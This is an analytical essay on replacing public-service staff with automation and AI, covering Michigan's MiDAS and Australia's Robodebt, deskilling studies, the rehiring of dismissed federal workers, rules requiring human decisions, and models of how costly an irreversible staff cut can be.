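Michigan was short of money after the 2008 financial crisis, and by 2010 its unemployment agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion, according to Carr (2024) in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*. The agency also needed to replace a 30-year-old computer system. According to Charette in *Michigan’s MiDAS Unemployment System*, the new system was meant to pay only people who qualified, handle claims faster, and save money by cutting more than 400 workers, about a third of the staff. The job cuts were thus part of the case for the system before anyone had seen it work.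 Kohl, in the legal case study *Automated Stategraft*, confirms that the state laid off many employees and used computerised processes instead.

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, went live in October 2013, and the number of people suspected of fraud soon rose fivefold. In most of these cases, the software made the finding of fraud and imposed the penalty by itself. Michigan charged a penalty of four times the disputed amount on top of repayment, so a person accused over $10,000 of benefits owed $50,000 before interest. The state could take the money from wages and tax refunds. Some claimants went bankrupt or lost their homes. Many had never received the notice because the agency had sent it to an old address.

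The agency's penalty fund grew from about $3 million to more than $69 million in a little over a year. Officials took the growth as a sign of success, so they had little reason to look for mistakes.

People often say that MiDAS was wrong 93 percent of the time. That figure comes from an early stage of the state's review, when it had checked 22,427 of about 53,600 cases, as the Associated Press (2017) reported. The completed review gives a better estimate. SBAM's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned*, from a small-business association, sets out the results:

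| How the agency reached the fraud finding | Cases reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85 percent |
| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44 percent |

The claimants in these cases had not appealed. A further 4,955 cases had already gone through appeals, according to WDET's *Hundreds Still Awaiting Vindication After Being Accused of Unemployment Fraud* (2017). Investigators did not necessarily halve the error rate, because the software may have passed them different kinds of cases. But human review did not make the system safe, since investigators still approved about 10,000 accusations that the state later withdrew.

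The software also created work for people. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reported that the backlog of appeals passed 26,000 in April 2015. In August 2015 the agency stopped letting the software decide fraud cases, and since then only trained staff have decided them, according to the State of Michigan's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The agency then had to recheck 62,784 old cases, which would take one full-time employee about 35 years at an hour per case.

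The agency refunded $20.8 million. About 3,000 people sued for the further damage, and in January 2024, more than eight years after they brought the case, a judge approved a $20 million settlement (Bridge Michigan, *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants*, 2024). They received an average of less than $7,000 each before legal fees. In November 2026 the agency launched a new system, MiUI, with a more modest aim than replacing a third of the staff. *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system* (Briscoe, 2026) reports that MiUI will automate routine claims so that staff can give more attention to complicated ones.

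### What carries over to modern AI

The Indiana and Michigan systems followed rules written by programmers, and neither could read a letter explaining that a claimant had missed an interview because she was in hospital, which is roughly what happened to one woman in Indiana who lost her Medicaid. A current language model could read the letter, find the missing document and explain the problem over the phone at any hour. The error rates from 2007 and 2013 are therefore almost no guide to how often a system built today would be wrong, and AI could plausibly relieve the crowding that did so much damage in Indiana and at Social Security.

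Other parts of the harm did not depend on the technology. Indiana treated a missing document as a refusal to cooperate, and Michigan treated a failure to respond as an admission of guilt. If an agency attaches the same rules to a much better model, claimants who cannot manage the process will lose benefits even if the model makes no factual errors, and the agency will record their departure as a saving. Removing the people who used to help can therefore hurt claimants even when the eligibility rules stay the same. The office closures are the clearest evidence, because there the agency withdrew help without automating any decision.

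Better models also make some mistakes harder to find. A faulty rule tends to fail the same way each time, so a lawyer who sees twenty identical accusations can guess the cause. A language model's mistakes may vary with the wording of each claim. An agency would need people to check a random sample of its decisions, including the ones nobody appeals.

### Support agents when the tool was down

Returning work to people helps only if they can still do it. The best evidence that using AI can leave workers more capable comes from customer service. *Generative AI at Work* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, 2025) followed 5,172 support agents at a large software company, about 1,600 of whom received an AI assistant in stages during 2020 and 2021. During customer chats, the assistant suggested replies that agents could send, edit or ignore.

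The economists compared agents who had the tool with those who did not yet have it, adjusting for individual differences and time in the job. Agents with the tool resolved 15 percent more problems an hour on average, an effect far too large to be chance. Newer and weaker agents gained the most. Agents with the tool and two months' experience did about as well as agents without it who had more than six months' experience. The best agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

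When the assistant stopped working, agents still handled chats faster than they had before the company introduced it. If they had merely copied its suggestions, they should have been no faster than before. The improvement was larger for agents who had used the assistant longer, especially those who had followed its advice closely, as one would expect if they were learning from it.

This is encouraging for reversibility, but the outages were short, and working quickly during one doesn't mean working well. The company did not assign the tool at random, and agents who followed the advice closely may already have been keener to learn. Most importantly, the agents still read every customer's message and chose every reply, and the tool had learned its suggestions partly from the company's best agents. A company that lets the AI answer customers directly gives its staff no such practice, so it cannot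 cite this study as evidence that they would be ready to take over.

### Colonoscopies without the AI

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, is the study people cite most often for deskilling. It used records from four Polish centres where doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, the centres introduced AI software that marks suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. They then used it on some days and not on others, so the researchers could compare examinations without AI before and after the doctors had become used to it.

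Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4 percent of the 648 patients they examined without AI. The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the fall reflects lost skill, then in about one patient in 17 the doctors missed adenomas they would previously have found.

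The same data give good reason for doubt. During the later period, the doctors also examined 734 patients with AI and found adenomas in 25.3 percent of them. That rate is higher than without AI but lower than before the software was introduced, although in most trials such software increases detection. Perhaps the later patients were healthier. The doctors were also busier, since the total number of examinations rose 74 percent, from 795 to 1,382, and tired or hurried doctors find fewer adenomas. Deskilling could also explain the pattern, if the AI made up for only part of the skill the doctors had lost.

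The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI during the same months, which would have helped to separate these explanations. Three months is also a very short time for such experienced doctors to lose a fifth of their detection rate. The study is a reason to run a proper trial, but it is weaker evidence of deskilling than its reputation suggests.

### Programmers and pupils

A randomised trial avoids the problem of changing patients. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a software library they had never used. Half, chosen at random, could ask an AI assistant for help. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI.

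The programmers who had used AI scored 50 percent on average, and the others scored 67 percent. The reported significance level implies a 95 percent range of roughly 4 to 30 points for the difference, so it is fairly certain that using AI lowered scores, but not by how much. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, which could have been chance. They did worst on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a person most needs when checking an AI's work.

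Scores seemed to depend on how the programmers used the assistant. Those who mostly had it write the code scored below 40 percent, while those who asked for explanations or questioned it about the code it had written scored 65 percent or more. The groups were small, and the programmers chose their own approach, so the higher scorers may simply have been more curious. The trial also tested people on the same day. It shows that they learned less of something new, which is different from losing a skill they already had.

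An experiment in Turkish high schools gives more convincing evidence about the effect of approach, because the researchers assigned the approach pupils used. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), by Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani and colleagues, describes how nearly 1,000 pupils practised mathematics with their usual materials, an ordinary chatbot, or a version that gave hints from teachers and withheld the answer. The researchers then took the AI away and set an exam.

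| | Practice grades, compared with no AI | Exam grades without AI, compared with pupils who never had it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48 percent higher | 17 percent lower |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127 percent higher | No clear difference |

The 17 percent fall was statistically significant. Pupils learning algebra differ greatly from claims examiners, and the exam followed soon after the practice. But the same underlying model harmed learning in one form and did no clear harm in the other, so "using AI" is too broad a description of the cause. The harm also didn't show in practice grades, so an employer who looked only at output while the AI was running would have thought both groups were doing very well.

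The support agents fit the same explanation. Their tool showed them a good answer to a problem they were already working on, and they saw at once how the customer reacted. A pupil who copies an answer, or a programmer who pastes in finished code, can skip the part of the work that builds the skill. If the doctors did lose skill, it was probably because they came to rely on the software to find what they used to find themselves. Whether AI erodes ability therefore seems to depend on whether workers learn from the tool or rely on it in place of their own thinking.

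Some loss of skill may be acceptable. A hospital could reasonably prefer doctors who find more adenomas with AI and fewer without it, provided that the AI almost never fails. The same trade-off is much worse for staff who must catch the AI's mistakes, because they need their own skill most when the system is running but giving wrong answers. The problem is more pressing with AI agents that complete whole tasks, since the person may see only the result.

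### Measuring whether skill comes back

None of these studies followed people for long enough after the AI's removal to see whether lost skill returned. The outages at the software company were brief, the doctors kept switching between AI and no AI, and the programmers and pupils took one test. The studies therefore don't show how long skill takes to return, which is what an institution most needs to know to estimate its rebuild time. Experienced people who are out of practice might recover in days, while people who learned the job with AI may never have had the skill.

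An employer could find out quite cheaply. Take the invented benefits agency whose examiners wrongly refused 2 percent of claims before it used AI, and suppose they now work from an AI's recommendations. The agency could turn the recommendations off for a random selection of claims and have a second examiner recheck the results. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in wrongful refusals from 2 to 5 percent, it would need about 585 claims from before the AI and 585 decided without it, because

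*n* ≈ 7.84 × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.95) ÷ 0.03² ≈ 585

At 20 claims a week, that would take one examiner about 29 weeks, or 29 examiners about one week. The agency could then keep the same examiners off the AI for another month and repeat the test, which would show whether practice had restored their accuracy. It has to collect the first set of claims before it introduces the AI, and finish the tests while it still employs the examiners.

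## Records of reversal, and rules meant to keep it possible

Once the examiners leave, the agency has to persuade them to return or train replacements, and the time this takes varies widely. The US nuclear weapons agency took back 350 people within a day of dismissing them. The office that manages federal buildings had regained roughly a tenth of its lost staff after a year.

Giving someone their job back a day after they lost it is a different kind of reversal from rebuilding a team. The returning employee still knows the work, the files and the colleagues, while an institution rebuilding a team needs money, permission to hire, applicants, and experienced people with time to train them.

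### Services Australia's 3,000 recruits

Services Australia pays the country's welfare benefits and handles claims under Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Its 2023-24 budget would have cut its staff from a yearly average of 28,560 full-time posts to 26,692. The Canberra Times reported that the agency's chief executive, Rebecca Skinner, told staff this was a return to normal after the pandemic. Later in 2023 the government changed course and committed A$228 million to hiring 3,000 permanent staff, according to the Department of Social Services' *3,000 extra staff to help Services Australia*.

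The recruits mainly offset the planned cut. By February 2024, average staffing for the year stood at 28,570, according to the NSW Liberals, a branch of the party then in opposition. That was ten posts more than before the cut, although the agency would have ended the year above the average because the recruits arrived partway through.

Government News reported that Services Australia had 1.35 million outstanding claims in early February 2024 and about 460,000 on 21 July. The backlog therefore fell by 890,000 in 24 weeks, or about 37,000 a week. The drop equals the number of claims the agency finished minus the number it received.

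The new staff had processed 1.4 million claims since they started, which was more than the drop in the backlog, so the backlog would have grown without them if nothing else had changed. But other things probably did change. Fewer people may have applied as the year went on, experienced staff may have worked more overtime, and the recruits may have taken easy claims that others would have finished quickly.

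A rough comparison supports the government's account. The agency processed about four million claims in the last quarter of 2024, or 300,000 a week, so clearing another 37,000 a week takes about 12 percent more output. Adding 3,000 people to a planned staff of 26,692 increases it by 11 percent. The match is partly luck, because many of the agency's employees do not process claims, but it suggests that a modest change in staffing can create or clear a very large queue.

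Average processing times, which the Department of Social Services' *Latest Services Australia data shows faster time across the board* sets out, fell for most types of claim:

| Average days to process a claim | January to March 2024 | July to September 2024 | October to December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid parental leave | 31 | 3 | 3 |
| Unemployment benefit (JobSeeker) | 27 | 6 | 8 |
| Age Pension | 84 | 49 | 32 |
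| Disability Support Pension | 109 | 71 | 57 |
| Aged care (customer claims) | 51 | 72 | 66 |

Processing of simple claims recovered within months and that of complicated ones more slowly, as one would expect if new staff learn the easy work first. Aged care claims took longer to process than before. The new staff were turning to more complex claims now that the backlog was gone, according to the Department of Social Services' *Landmark investment in Services Australia delivers major improvements for all Australians*, which presented the July to September figures.

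The two main parties blamed each other for the backlog. Labor minister Bill Shorten said the previous government had slashed jobs and that the agency had employed about 37,000 people in 2011-12. The Liberals replied that staffing had risen since they left office while service got much worse, and blamed neglected digital systems. Processing a low-income card took 16 days when they lost power and 82.5 days by December 2023. Both accounts can be partly true. The planned cut shows the government was willing to shrink the agency shortly before it found it needed more people, but the cut cannot explain a decline that began while staffing was higher.

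### After Robodebt

Whatever caused the backlog, the government was in a poor position to offer automation as the remedy. Between 2016 and 2019, it used tax records to accuse welfare recipients of owing money under a scheme known as Robodebt. The scheme often spread a person's annual income evenly over the year, so someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and then properly claimed benefits for the other six would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, even while out of work. Robodebt raised more than half a million inaccurate debts, according to Information Age, and ended in 2020 after the Federal Court found it unlawful. Santow and Sacher (2026) write that putting it right cost about A$2 billion.

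A royal commission reported on the scheme in July 2023, a few months before the hiring began. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) promised to put people back at the centre of services and accepted in principle that vulnerable claimants should have more face-to-face support. Shorten described the recruitment as bringing "the humans back into human services". Services Australia had paused its use of automation for welfare claims after the scandal. The pause may have added to the backlog, so the shortage may have resulted partly from repairing an earlier mistake.

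The agency has since returned to automation. Services Australia's *Automation and Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-27* (2025) counts more than 600 automated processes, about 95 percent of which follow fixed rules. It promises that AI will complement staff, "not replace them", and that systems will have off switches, which are useful only if somebody can do the work once the system is off. Automation already processes some basic claims from start to finish, and Information Age's *'Can you do my tax?'* (2026) reports that the agency is preparing for AI agents.

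The 2026-27 budget cuts Services Australia's average staffing from 30,888 to 30,212, or about 2 percent, according to the agency's *Entity resources and planned performance* (2026). Posts that depend on temporary extra funding fall from 4,241 to 2,844, while all other posts rise by 721. The government did not cite AI as the reason. It is paying A$1.7 billion over two years to keep about 3,000 additional staff, but the measure ends on 30 June 2028, according to Services Australia's *Budget 2026-27* (2026). The staff recruited in 2023 got permanent jobs, but much of the agency's restored capacity still depends on temporary funding.

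### Undoing a dismissal and rebuilding a team

The U.S. federal government has reversed far more dismissals, mostly under pressure. Courts ordered around half of the 25,747 rehirings that Brookings counted. In about a quarter of the cases, agencies acted without a court decision or before one. These cases are better evidence that managers found they needed the people. Some of the examples behind the count are only plans or invitations, such as 800 State Department jobs that former aid workers could apply for, so the number of people who returned to work may be lower.

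Even the fastest reversal did not protect staffing for long. The National Nuclear Security Administration got its 350 employees back, but the wider programme of voluntary departures and hiring restrictions continued. Citing a GAO audit, Newhouse (2026), in *Oversight of nuclear material security cut back due to civil service reductions*, reports that by October 2026 the agency had lost more staff than it had recently gained through hiring and had cut back its oversight of nuclear material security.

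The General Services Administration (GSA) took longer to recall staff. Its workforce shrank by nearly 40 percent after October 2024, according to *GSA rebuilding staff after DOGE-driven workforce cuts* (Chaedrol, 2026). The Public Buildings Service, its property arm, fell from 5,655 people in January 2025 to 2,853 in August. In September the agency cancelled 392 dismissals, and the following spring it announced new hiring, GlobeSt (2026) reported. The recalled staff had been away for seven months, while the agency kept paying for offices and leases tied to their empty posts, according to Straight Arrow News' *Trump administration to rehire hundreds after GSA layoffs ordered by DOGE*.

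In August 2026 the Public Buildings Service had just posted 142 vacancies but was still more than 2,500 people smaller than in January 2025, according to Government Executive's *GSA looks to ‘meaningfully increase’ hiring to replenish its workforce* (2026). It had therefore regained at most about 300 of the 2,800 people it had lost. The Jackpot's *After DOGE-era Cuts, GSA Resumes Hiring, Scrutinizes In-office Attendance for Employees* quotes a report that GSA still wanted a lower total headcount while it hired, so the slow recovery was partly deliberate and doesn't show how quickly the agency could have rebuilt.

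GSA had also made rebuilding harder by cutting staff before working out which skills it needed. GAO found that other agencies no longer knew whom to contact about their buildings and had to delay projects, according to Government Executive's *Severe staffing cuts at GSA are harming agencies across government, watchdog says* (2026). Bureaucracy Times' *GSA Cut Staff, Then Lost Track of Its Own Data* (2026), a blog post about another GAO report, describes property-disposal data missing nearly 45 percent of its values. The post attributes the gaps to the staff cuts, though some could be older.

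In November 2026, GSA's procurement arm announced that it wanted to hire 1,000 employees, with an emphasis on entry-level jobs (Robles, 2026, *GSA procurement shop aims to hire 1,000 employees with an entry-level emphasis*). Entry-level hires can restore the headcount well before they gain the experience that was lost.

Other agencies are rebuilding at different speeds. Social Security lost 1,727 customer service representatives between the start of 2025 and May 2026 but had hired more than 500 call-centre employees by mid-2026, according to NOTUS's *DOGE Is Officially Ending. Agencies Are Hiring Again*. While it waited for more, it asked risk and quality staff to volunteer for 120 days on the phones, which took them away from checking the agency's work. The health department laid off 10,000 people and now wants to hire 12,000. A programme to attract young technologists had filled 125 of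 its 1,000 places.

Money and vacancies don't guarantee applicants. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that job applications to the Department of Veterans Affairs fell by half in the first months of fiscal 2026. The department was also restricting hiring, which may have discouraged applicants. The Air Force and Space Force want to hire more than 6,000 civilians after nearly 10,700 left through the resignation programme. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force, Space Force Seek 6,000 Civilian Hires*, the defence analyst Todd Harrison warned that the cuts and a proposed pay freeze could deter recruits.

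There is less direct evidence about former employees. The candidate who turned down the National Endowment for the Humanities is a single case, and nobody seems to have counted how many others would refuse. Sometimes the institution refuses. The Agency for International Development told a contractor not to hire its former staff to wind down aid programmes, because they might have to audit their own past decisions. The concern about conflicts of interest is reasonable, but the instruction excludes the people who know the programmes best.

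Reversals also cost money. The Education Department's research arm rushed to shrink, then rehired researchers and restored contracts, at a cost of millions of dollars, according to Newhouse's *Rehired researchers, restored contracts* (2026).

### Services that came back from contractors

The federal rehirings all followed one unusual year, but local governments have a longer record. For decades, American cities and counties have handed services such as refuse collection and road repair to contractors, and taken some of those services back. Amir Hefetz and Mildred Warner studied this in *Privatization and Its Reverse* (2004) and later work by comparing the answers that several hundred local governments gave to the same national survey five years apart.

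Between 1992 and 1997, governments newly contracted out about 18 percent of the services in the comparison and brought about 11 percent back in-house. Between 1997 and 2002, they contracted out about 12 percent and brought back 18 percent. These are shares of all services, including those never contracted out. If a city had contracted out 40 of every 100 services at the start, bringing 11 back would mean reversing more than a quarter of those contracts within five years.

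The true rate may be somewhat lower, because different officials often filled in the survey each time, and a service they classified differently would look like a change. Even so, reversal was a normal part of managing contracts. Governments that took services back most often complained of poor quality and smaller savings than expected, the same complaints that led HMRC and Klarna to bring people back.

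Reversals will probably be less common with AI, for two reasons. When a city ends a refuse contract, it can hire the contractor's drivers, who need jobs. An agency that stops using an AI system has no such workforce to hire. Many cities also keep some of their own crews working alongside a contractor, which gives them a way to compare costs and a team they can expand. An agency that automates a task completely has neither. The local government figures are therefore best read as an upper limit on how often institutions will reverse automation, unless they deliberately keep people doing part of the work.

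### What determines rebuild time

The earlier cases and these ones suggest a rough comparison:

| Occupation | Training | Recruits | Records and supervisors | Terms of employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit claims officers | 6 to 8 weeks, then years of practice | Plentiful in Australia | Mostly survive a partial cut | Public jobs, sometimes on temporary funding |
| Customer service agents | Usually weeks | Plentiful, with high turnover | Call records survive; team leaders may leave | Often a contractor's employees |
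| Content reviewers | Short for the rules, long for local knowledge | Depends on the language | Written rules survive; experience leaves with the team | Usually a contractor's employees |
| Federal property staff | Varies by specialism | Some former staff available | GSA lost contacts and may have lost data | Public jobs that need approval to fill |
| Air traffic controllers | 2 to 3 years | Limited by training places | Survive, but senior controllers have little spare time | Public jobs |

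Training time alone is a poor guide to how quickly an agency can recover. Building managers need far less training than controllers, yet GSA's property arm recovered slowly because its leaders approved little hiring for a year and still wanted a smaller agency. Services Australia recovered quickly partly because it had kept most of its staff. It added about one recruit for every nine existing staff, so recruits could learn from many colleagues who still processed claims every day. If an agency had automated those claims five years earlier, the same applicants would have had nobody to teach them.

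The training figure for claims officers comes from *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025), a study of American unemployment and food-aid offices. The figure understates how long it takes to become fully competent. One employee of California's unemployment agency still called himself "the new guy" after 17 years. When that agency hired more people early in the pandemic, some tasks took two to five times longer because senior staff had to stop and teach. An institution that waits for an emergency to start rebuilding will therefore lose capacity at first.

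### Requiring a civil servant to decide

If rebuilding is slow, a law could stop institutions from losing the people in the first place. The nearest American example is the merit-staffing rule, which requires states to use civil servants hired on ability for certain benefits work. Congress introduced it for unemployment insurance in 1939 to stop some states from giving the jobs to political supporters, not to preserve a human alternative to computers.

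Guidance from the US Labor Department in January 2021 reserves several tasks for these civil servants, including advising people on whether they qualify, analysing the facts of a claim and deciding it. It also forbids automated findings of fraud or overpayment, which did so much damage in Michigan. Federal food aid regulations let only merit staff interview applicants and certify that they qualify, with exceptions for groups such as disaster victims.

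Ho and colleagues show that the current rules contradict each other. A 2012 Labor Department handbook accepts automated decisions where the facts allow only one conclusion, but the later guidance appears to prohibit them. The Agriculture Department, which oversees food aid, has endorsed software that prepares a case for an official to decide. Its 2024 guidance on advanced automation relies mainly on a rule that requires states to report major changes but does not limit what they may automate.

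These rules protect the official's role but don't set a minimum number of officials. A state could satisfy them with a handful of people who approve an AI's recommendations all day. Deadlines should prevent that, because meeting them with human decision-makers requires a minimum staff. States are supposed to make most first unemployment payments within two or three weeks and process food-aid applications within 30 days. But the penalties are weak. States that miss the unemployment standards write corrective plans, of which there were 874 in 2022. The only stronger sanction is to withdraw all administrative funding, which the government seems never to have done. The Agriculture Department's nutrition office has replaced only 0.3 percent of the employees who left, according to NOTUS, so it may struggle to supervise what states automate.

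Federal funding also works against the rule. The federal government pays states to run unemployment insurance according to how many claims they handle, so funding falls when unemployment falls. It dropped by about a third in real terms between 2010 and 2019. When the pandemic arrived, claims rose to between 11 and 33 times their previous level. Minnesota's agency had about 1,500 staff and would have needed about 4,000, which it called "impractical".

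This is also the main objection to requiring human decisions. Around 250,000 of the people who applied early in the pandemic waited more than 70 days for their first payment, and no realistic hiring programme would have prevented all of those delays. Human decisions are also unreliable. In 2023, 45 percent of food-aid denials were wrong or broke the required procedure. Strictly enforcing the rule could preserve this process and keep an accurate system from people who need money for food.

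### A right to reach a person

Other laws give rights to the claimant or customer. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, in force since 2018, restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. Where the regulation allows such a decision because it is necessary for a contract or the person has consented, that person can demand human intervention and contest the result.

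Australia has no general equivalent yet. In September 2026 the independent member of parliament Kate Chaney introduced a bill to regulate automated government decisions (Kate Chaney MP, *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026*, 2026). It would require transparency, human oversight and rights of review, according to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*. The government is unlikely to support the bill because it is still consulting on its own framework, three years after the royal commission asked for one (report of the government's position reproduced in Kate Chaney MP, 2026). Santow and Sacher warn that a separate bill would allow automated decisions in the national disability scheme with few safeguards. The Department of Veterans' Affairs says trained staff will keep deciding claims while it tests an AI document reader, but this is a policy that a later minister could change.

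A right to human review keeps fewer people employed than it may seem to. Suppose an AI system decides 20,000 claims a week and 2 percent of claimants ask for a human review. If each review takes half an hour, the 400 requests take 200 hours, which is work for about six full-time staff. Six reviewers can correct individual mistakes, but they cannot take over work that used to need 1,000 examiners. Without a time limit on reviews, the agency could employ only three reviewers and let the requests pile up.

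A right to speak to a person is more valuable with a time limit. Spain passed a customer service law in December 2025 that requires large companies to offer callers a person and to answer most calls within about three minutes. A company can meet that standard only by employing enough agents at busy times. The objection is that customers eventually pay for those agents, including customers who would happily have used a chatbot. The law also covers customer service rather than benefit decisions, and a quick answer from a person who can't change the outcome would do little to help a claimant.

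### Fallback duties in US federal guidance

An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, M-25-21, sets minimum practices for US federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that serve as a main basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to adopt the practices or stop using the systems. They must test the AI before using it, monitor it, train its operators and provide suitable human oversight. Where practicable, the system must have a fail-safe that limits serious harm. Where appropriate, people harmed by a decision should have access to timely human review and an appeal.

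The memorandum dropped its 2024 predecessor's requirement that agencies let people opt out of some AI decisions in favour of a human alternative where practicable. Neither version specified how many staff must be able to take over, or how quickly. A fail-safe can simply stop the system. At a benefits office, that would prevent further wrong decisions, but it would also stop payments unless examiners were available.

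The memorandum also lets an agency's chief AI officer waive a practice in a particular case, for instance if following it would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. This is sensible in a real emergency, but it could also allow self-created necessity as a justification, because an agency that has dismissed its reviewers can truthfully say that human review would halt its work. The waiver would be safer if the agency had to state how the shortage of reviewers arose and when it would end.

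Keeping fallback staff is less expensive if they do some of the regular work instead of waiting for a failure. In the invented agency with 1,000 examiners, 200 could go on deciding a random fifth of all claims. They would stay in practice, provide a standard for checking the AI and be ready to train others. The agency would still pay a fifth of its old examiner payroll for work that the AI might do more cheaply. Whether the expense is worthwhile depends on how likely a long failure is and how much claimants would suffer during one. An agency whose claimants depend on weekly payments has far more reason to keep these staff than a retailer answering questions about parcels.

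### Evaluating AI before cutting staff

Ho and colleagues doubt that rules about who decides can settle the matter, and propose that agencies measure how well people and AI perform. They base this on *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case about ending a man's disability benefits. The court held that the procedure the government owes someone depends on what the person stands to lose, the risk of a wrong decision, the value of further safeguards, and the cost to the government. An agency that has never measured its error rate cannot assess the risk of a wrong decision or the value of further safeguards. Ho and colleagues argue that adopting AI without evaluation probably violates due process and is probably arbitrary under administrative law.

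No general rule yet requires agencies to complete such an evaluation before they cut staff. M-25-21 requires testing before high-impact systems go live, but does not cover when an agency may eliminate the posts. The study's proposal is also mainly about whether the AI is good enough to use, not whether the agency could manage without it. Managers may let the last examiners go because a system has passed every test.

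Evaluation takes time, so people in a queue wait longer. One American state said that its AI had cleared a massive backlog in a month. But skipping the test can also cause delays. California stopped payment on 1.1 million unemployment claims that a vendor's software had marked as suspicious, and more than half turned out to be legitimate. Checking a random sample first would have taken a few staff some weeks. A test should also measure the existing human process, since an AI that wrongly refuses 10 percent of food-aid claims would be much more accurate than some offices and much less accurate than others.

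A budget rule could tie staffing to the evaluation by applying the advice auditors gave HMRC, which was to wait for results before planning cuts. After Robodebt, Australia's royal commission recommended that agencies document the assumptions and data behind the savings they claim from compliance measures, and the government agreed. Extending that duty to savings from AI would require little new law. Rebecca Fawcett, who leads the main public service union, told a parliamentary inquiry in October 2026 that governments might mistake the extra capacity AI gives staff for budget savings, according to The Queenslander's *Burnout warning as AI rolled out for public servants* (2026). She has an interest in protecting her members' jobs, but HMRC made much the same mistake with its digital services.

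The end of Services Australia's extra funding in June 2028 gives it a natural date for such a decision. If it measures what its AI agents can do before then, the government can compare the results with the work of about 3,000 people who are still there. If the funding lapses first, the government will have cut jobs in anticipation of what AI can do, without having to announce the cut.

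## Models of lost capacity, and what they imply at scale

Testing an AI system before letting anyone go costs money, because the institution keeps paying people it may not need. Whether the test is worth the money depends on how hard the cut would be to reverse. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out how to account for irreversibility in a decision, using the example of wild land that somebody wants to develop. Development is permanent, but an owner who waits a year can still develop the land then, when people may know better what it is worth. Arrow and Fisher showed that being able to choose later has a value of its own, often called option value, which an ordinary comparison of expected costs and benefits leaves out.

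### The price of a cut that is hard to reverse

Suppose an agency can save 10 (in millions of dollars, say) each year by replacing a team with AI. There is a 0.3 chance that the AI will prove a failure in its first year, and the agency would then have to rebuild the team at a cost of *R*. Alternatively, it can wait a year, run the AI alongside the team, and cut the team only if the AI works. Waiting gives up the first year's saving of 10 but avoids a 0.3 chance of paying *R*. From the second year on, the two choices lead to the same place. So

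gain from waiting = 0.3*R* − 10

which is positive when *R* is more than about 33.

Budget planners usually compare cutting staff with keeping everyone forever, which can mislead them badly. Suppose an AI system has a 70% chance of working, in which case cutting staff saves 10 a year for ten years. If it fails after the first year, rebuilding costs 100. Cutting now is worth 10 + 0.7 × 90 − 0.3 × 100 = 43 on average, which looks excellent beside the zero from never cutting. But waiting a year to see whether the system works is worth 0.7 × 90 = 63. An agency that never considered waiting would approve the cut and end up 20 worse off on average than if it had waited. Each extra 10 of rebuilding cost lowers the value of cutting now by 3. A budget that books the saving in advance leaves out this cost of irreversibility.

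The same calculation can favour cutting first. A rebuilding cost of 33 is more than three years of savings, and a call centre that can train new agents in weeks would seldom spend that much on recruitment and training. Harm to callers or claimants while nobody can do the work properly can push the cost past 33. Institutions rarely pay for all of that harm, so their own estimate of *R* will tend to be too low.

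Waiting helps only if the agency learns something from the trial. If the trial would expose only half of the bad systems, and the rest failed a year after the cut, waiting would be worthwhile only when rebuilding cost more than about 57. An agency with a poor trial therefore has a reason to improve it, but may also have a reason not to wait.

### How lost skill could become permanent

The example treats the cost of rebuilding as a fixed number. Two models from 2026 describe how that cost might grow while AI does the work, and two more explain why firms might cut too far even if they saw the danger. All four show what would happen under their assumptions, not what is happening in any real workforce.

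Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, follow two quantities that run from 0 to 1. *H* is how well people can do a task without AI, and *D* is the share of the task they delegate. People's ability changes over time according to

d*H*/d*t* = *α*(*H* + *ε*)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − *βHD*

The first part is learning. It happens only on the work people still do, 1 − *D*, and goes faster if they have some skill to build on. The small number *ε*, set at 0.01, lets people relearn slowly from nothing. The second part is forgetting, which grows with delegation. Delegation itself changes according to

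d*D*/d*t* = *γ*(*K* − *H*)(1 − *D*)*D* + *δ*(1 − *D*)*D*²

where *K* is the ability of the AI. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are, and they also copy each other. Delegation lowers their skill, which widens the gap between them and the AI and gives them more reason to delegate.

Park and colleagues simulated 100 people for 200 steps with AI of different abilities:

| Ability of the AI | People's final ability without it |
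|---|---|
| Below 0.80 | Above 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.59 |
| 0.90 | 0.16 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 |

The fall is steepest at around 0.85, where a small improvement in the AI can cause a large loss of human skill. The paradox's name comes from ecology, where a richer food supply can destabilise predator and prey populations.

Regular practice helps less than the 92 percent improvement reported by Park and colleagues suggests. With AI at 0.90, making everyone do 20 percent of their tasks unaided raises ability from 0.16 to 0.31, which is still less than a third of full ability. Raising it above half requires everyone to do 40 percent unaided. Having a fifth of the staff do all their tasks unaided would help more than spreading the same amount of unaided work across everyone, because in the equation people who delegate nothing don't forget anything.

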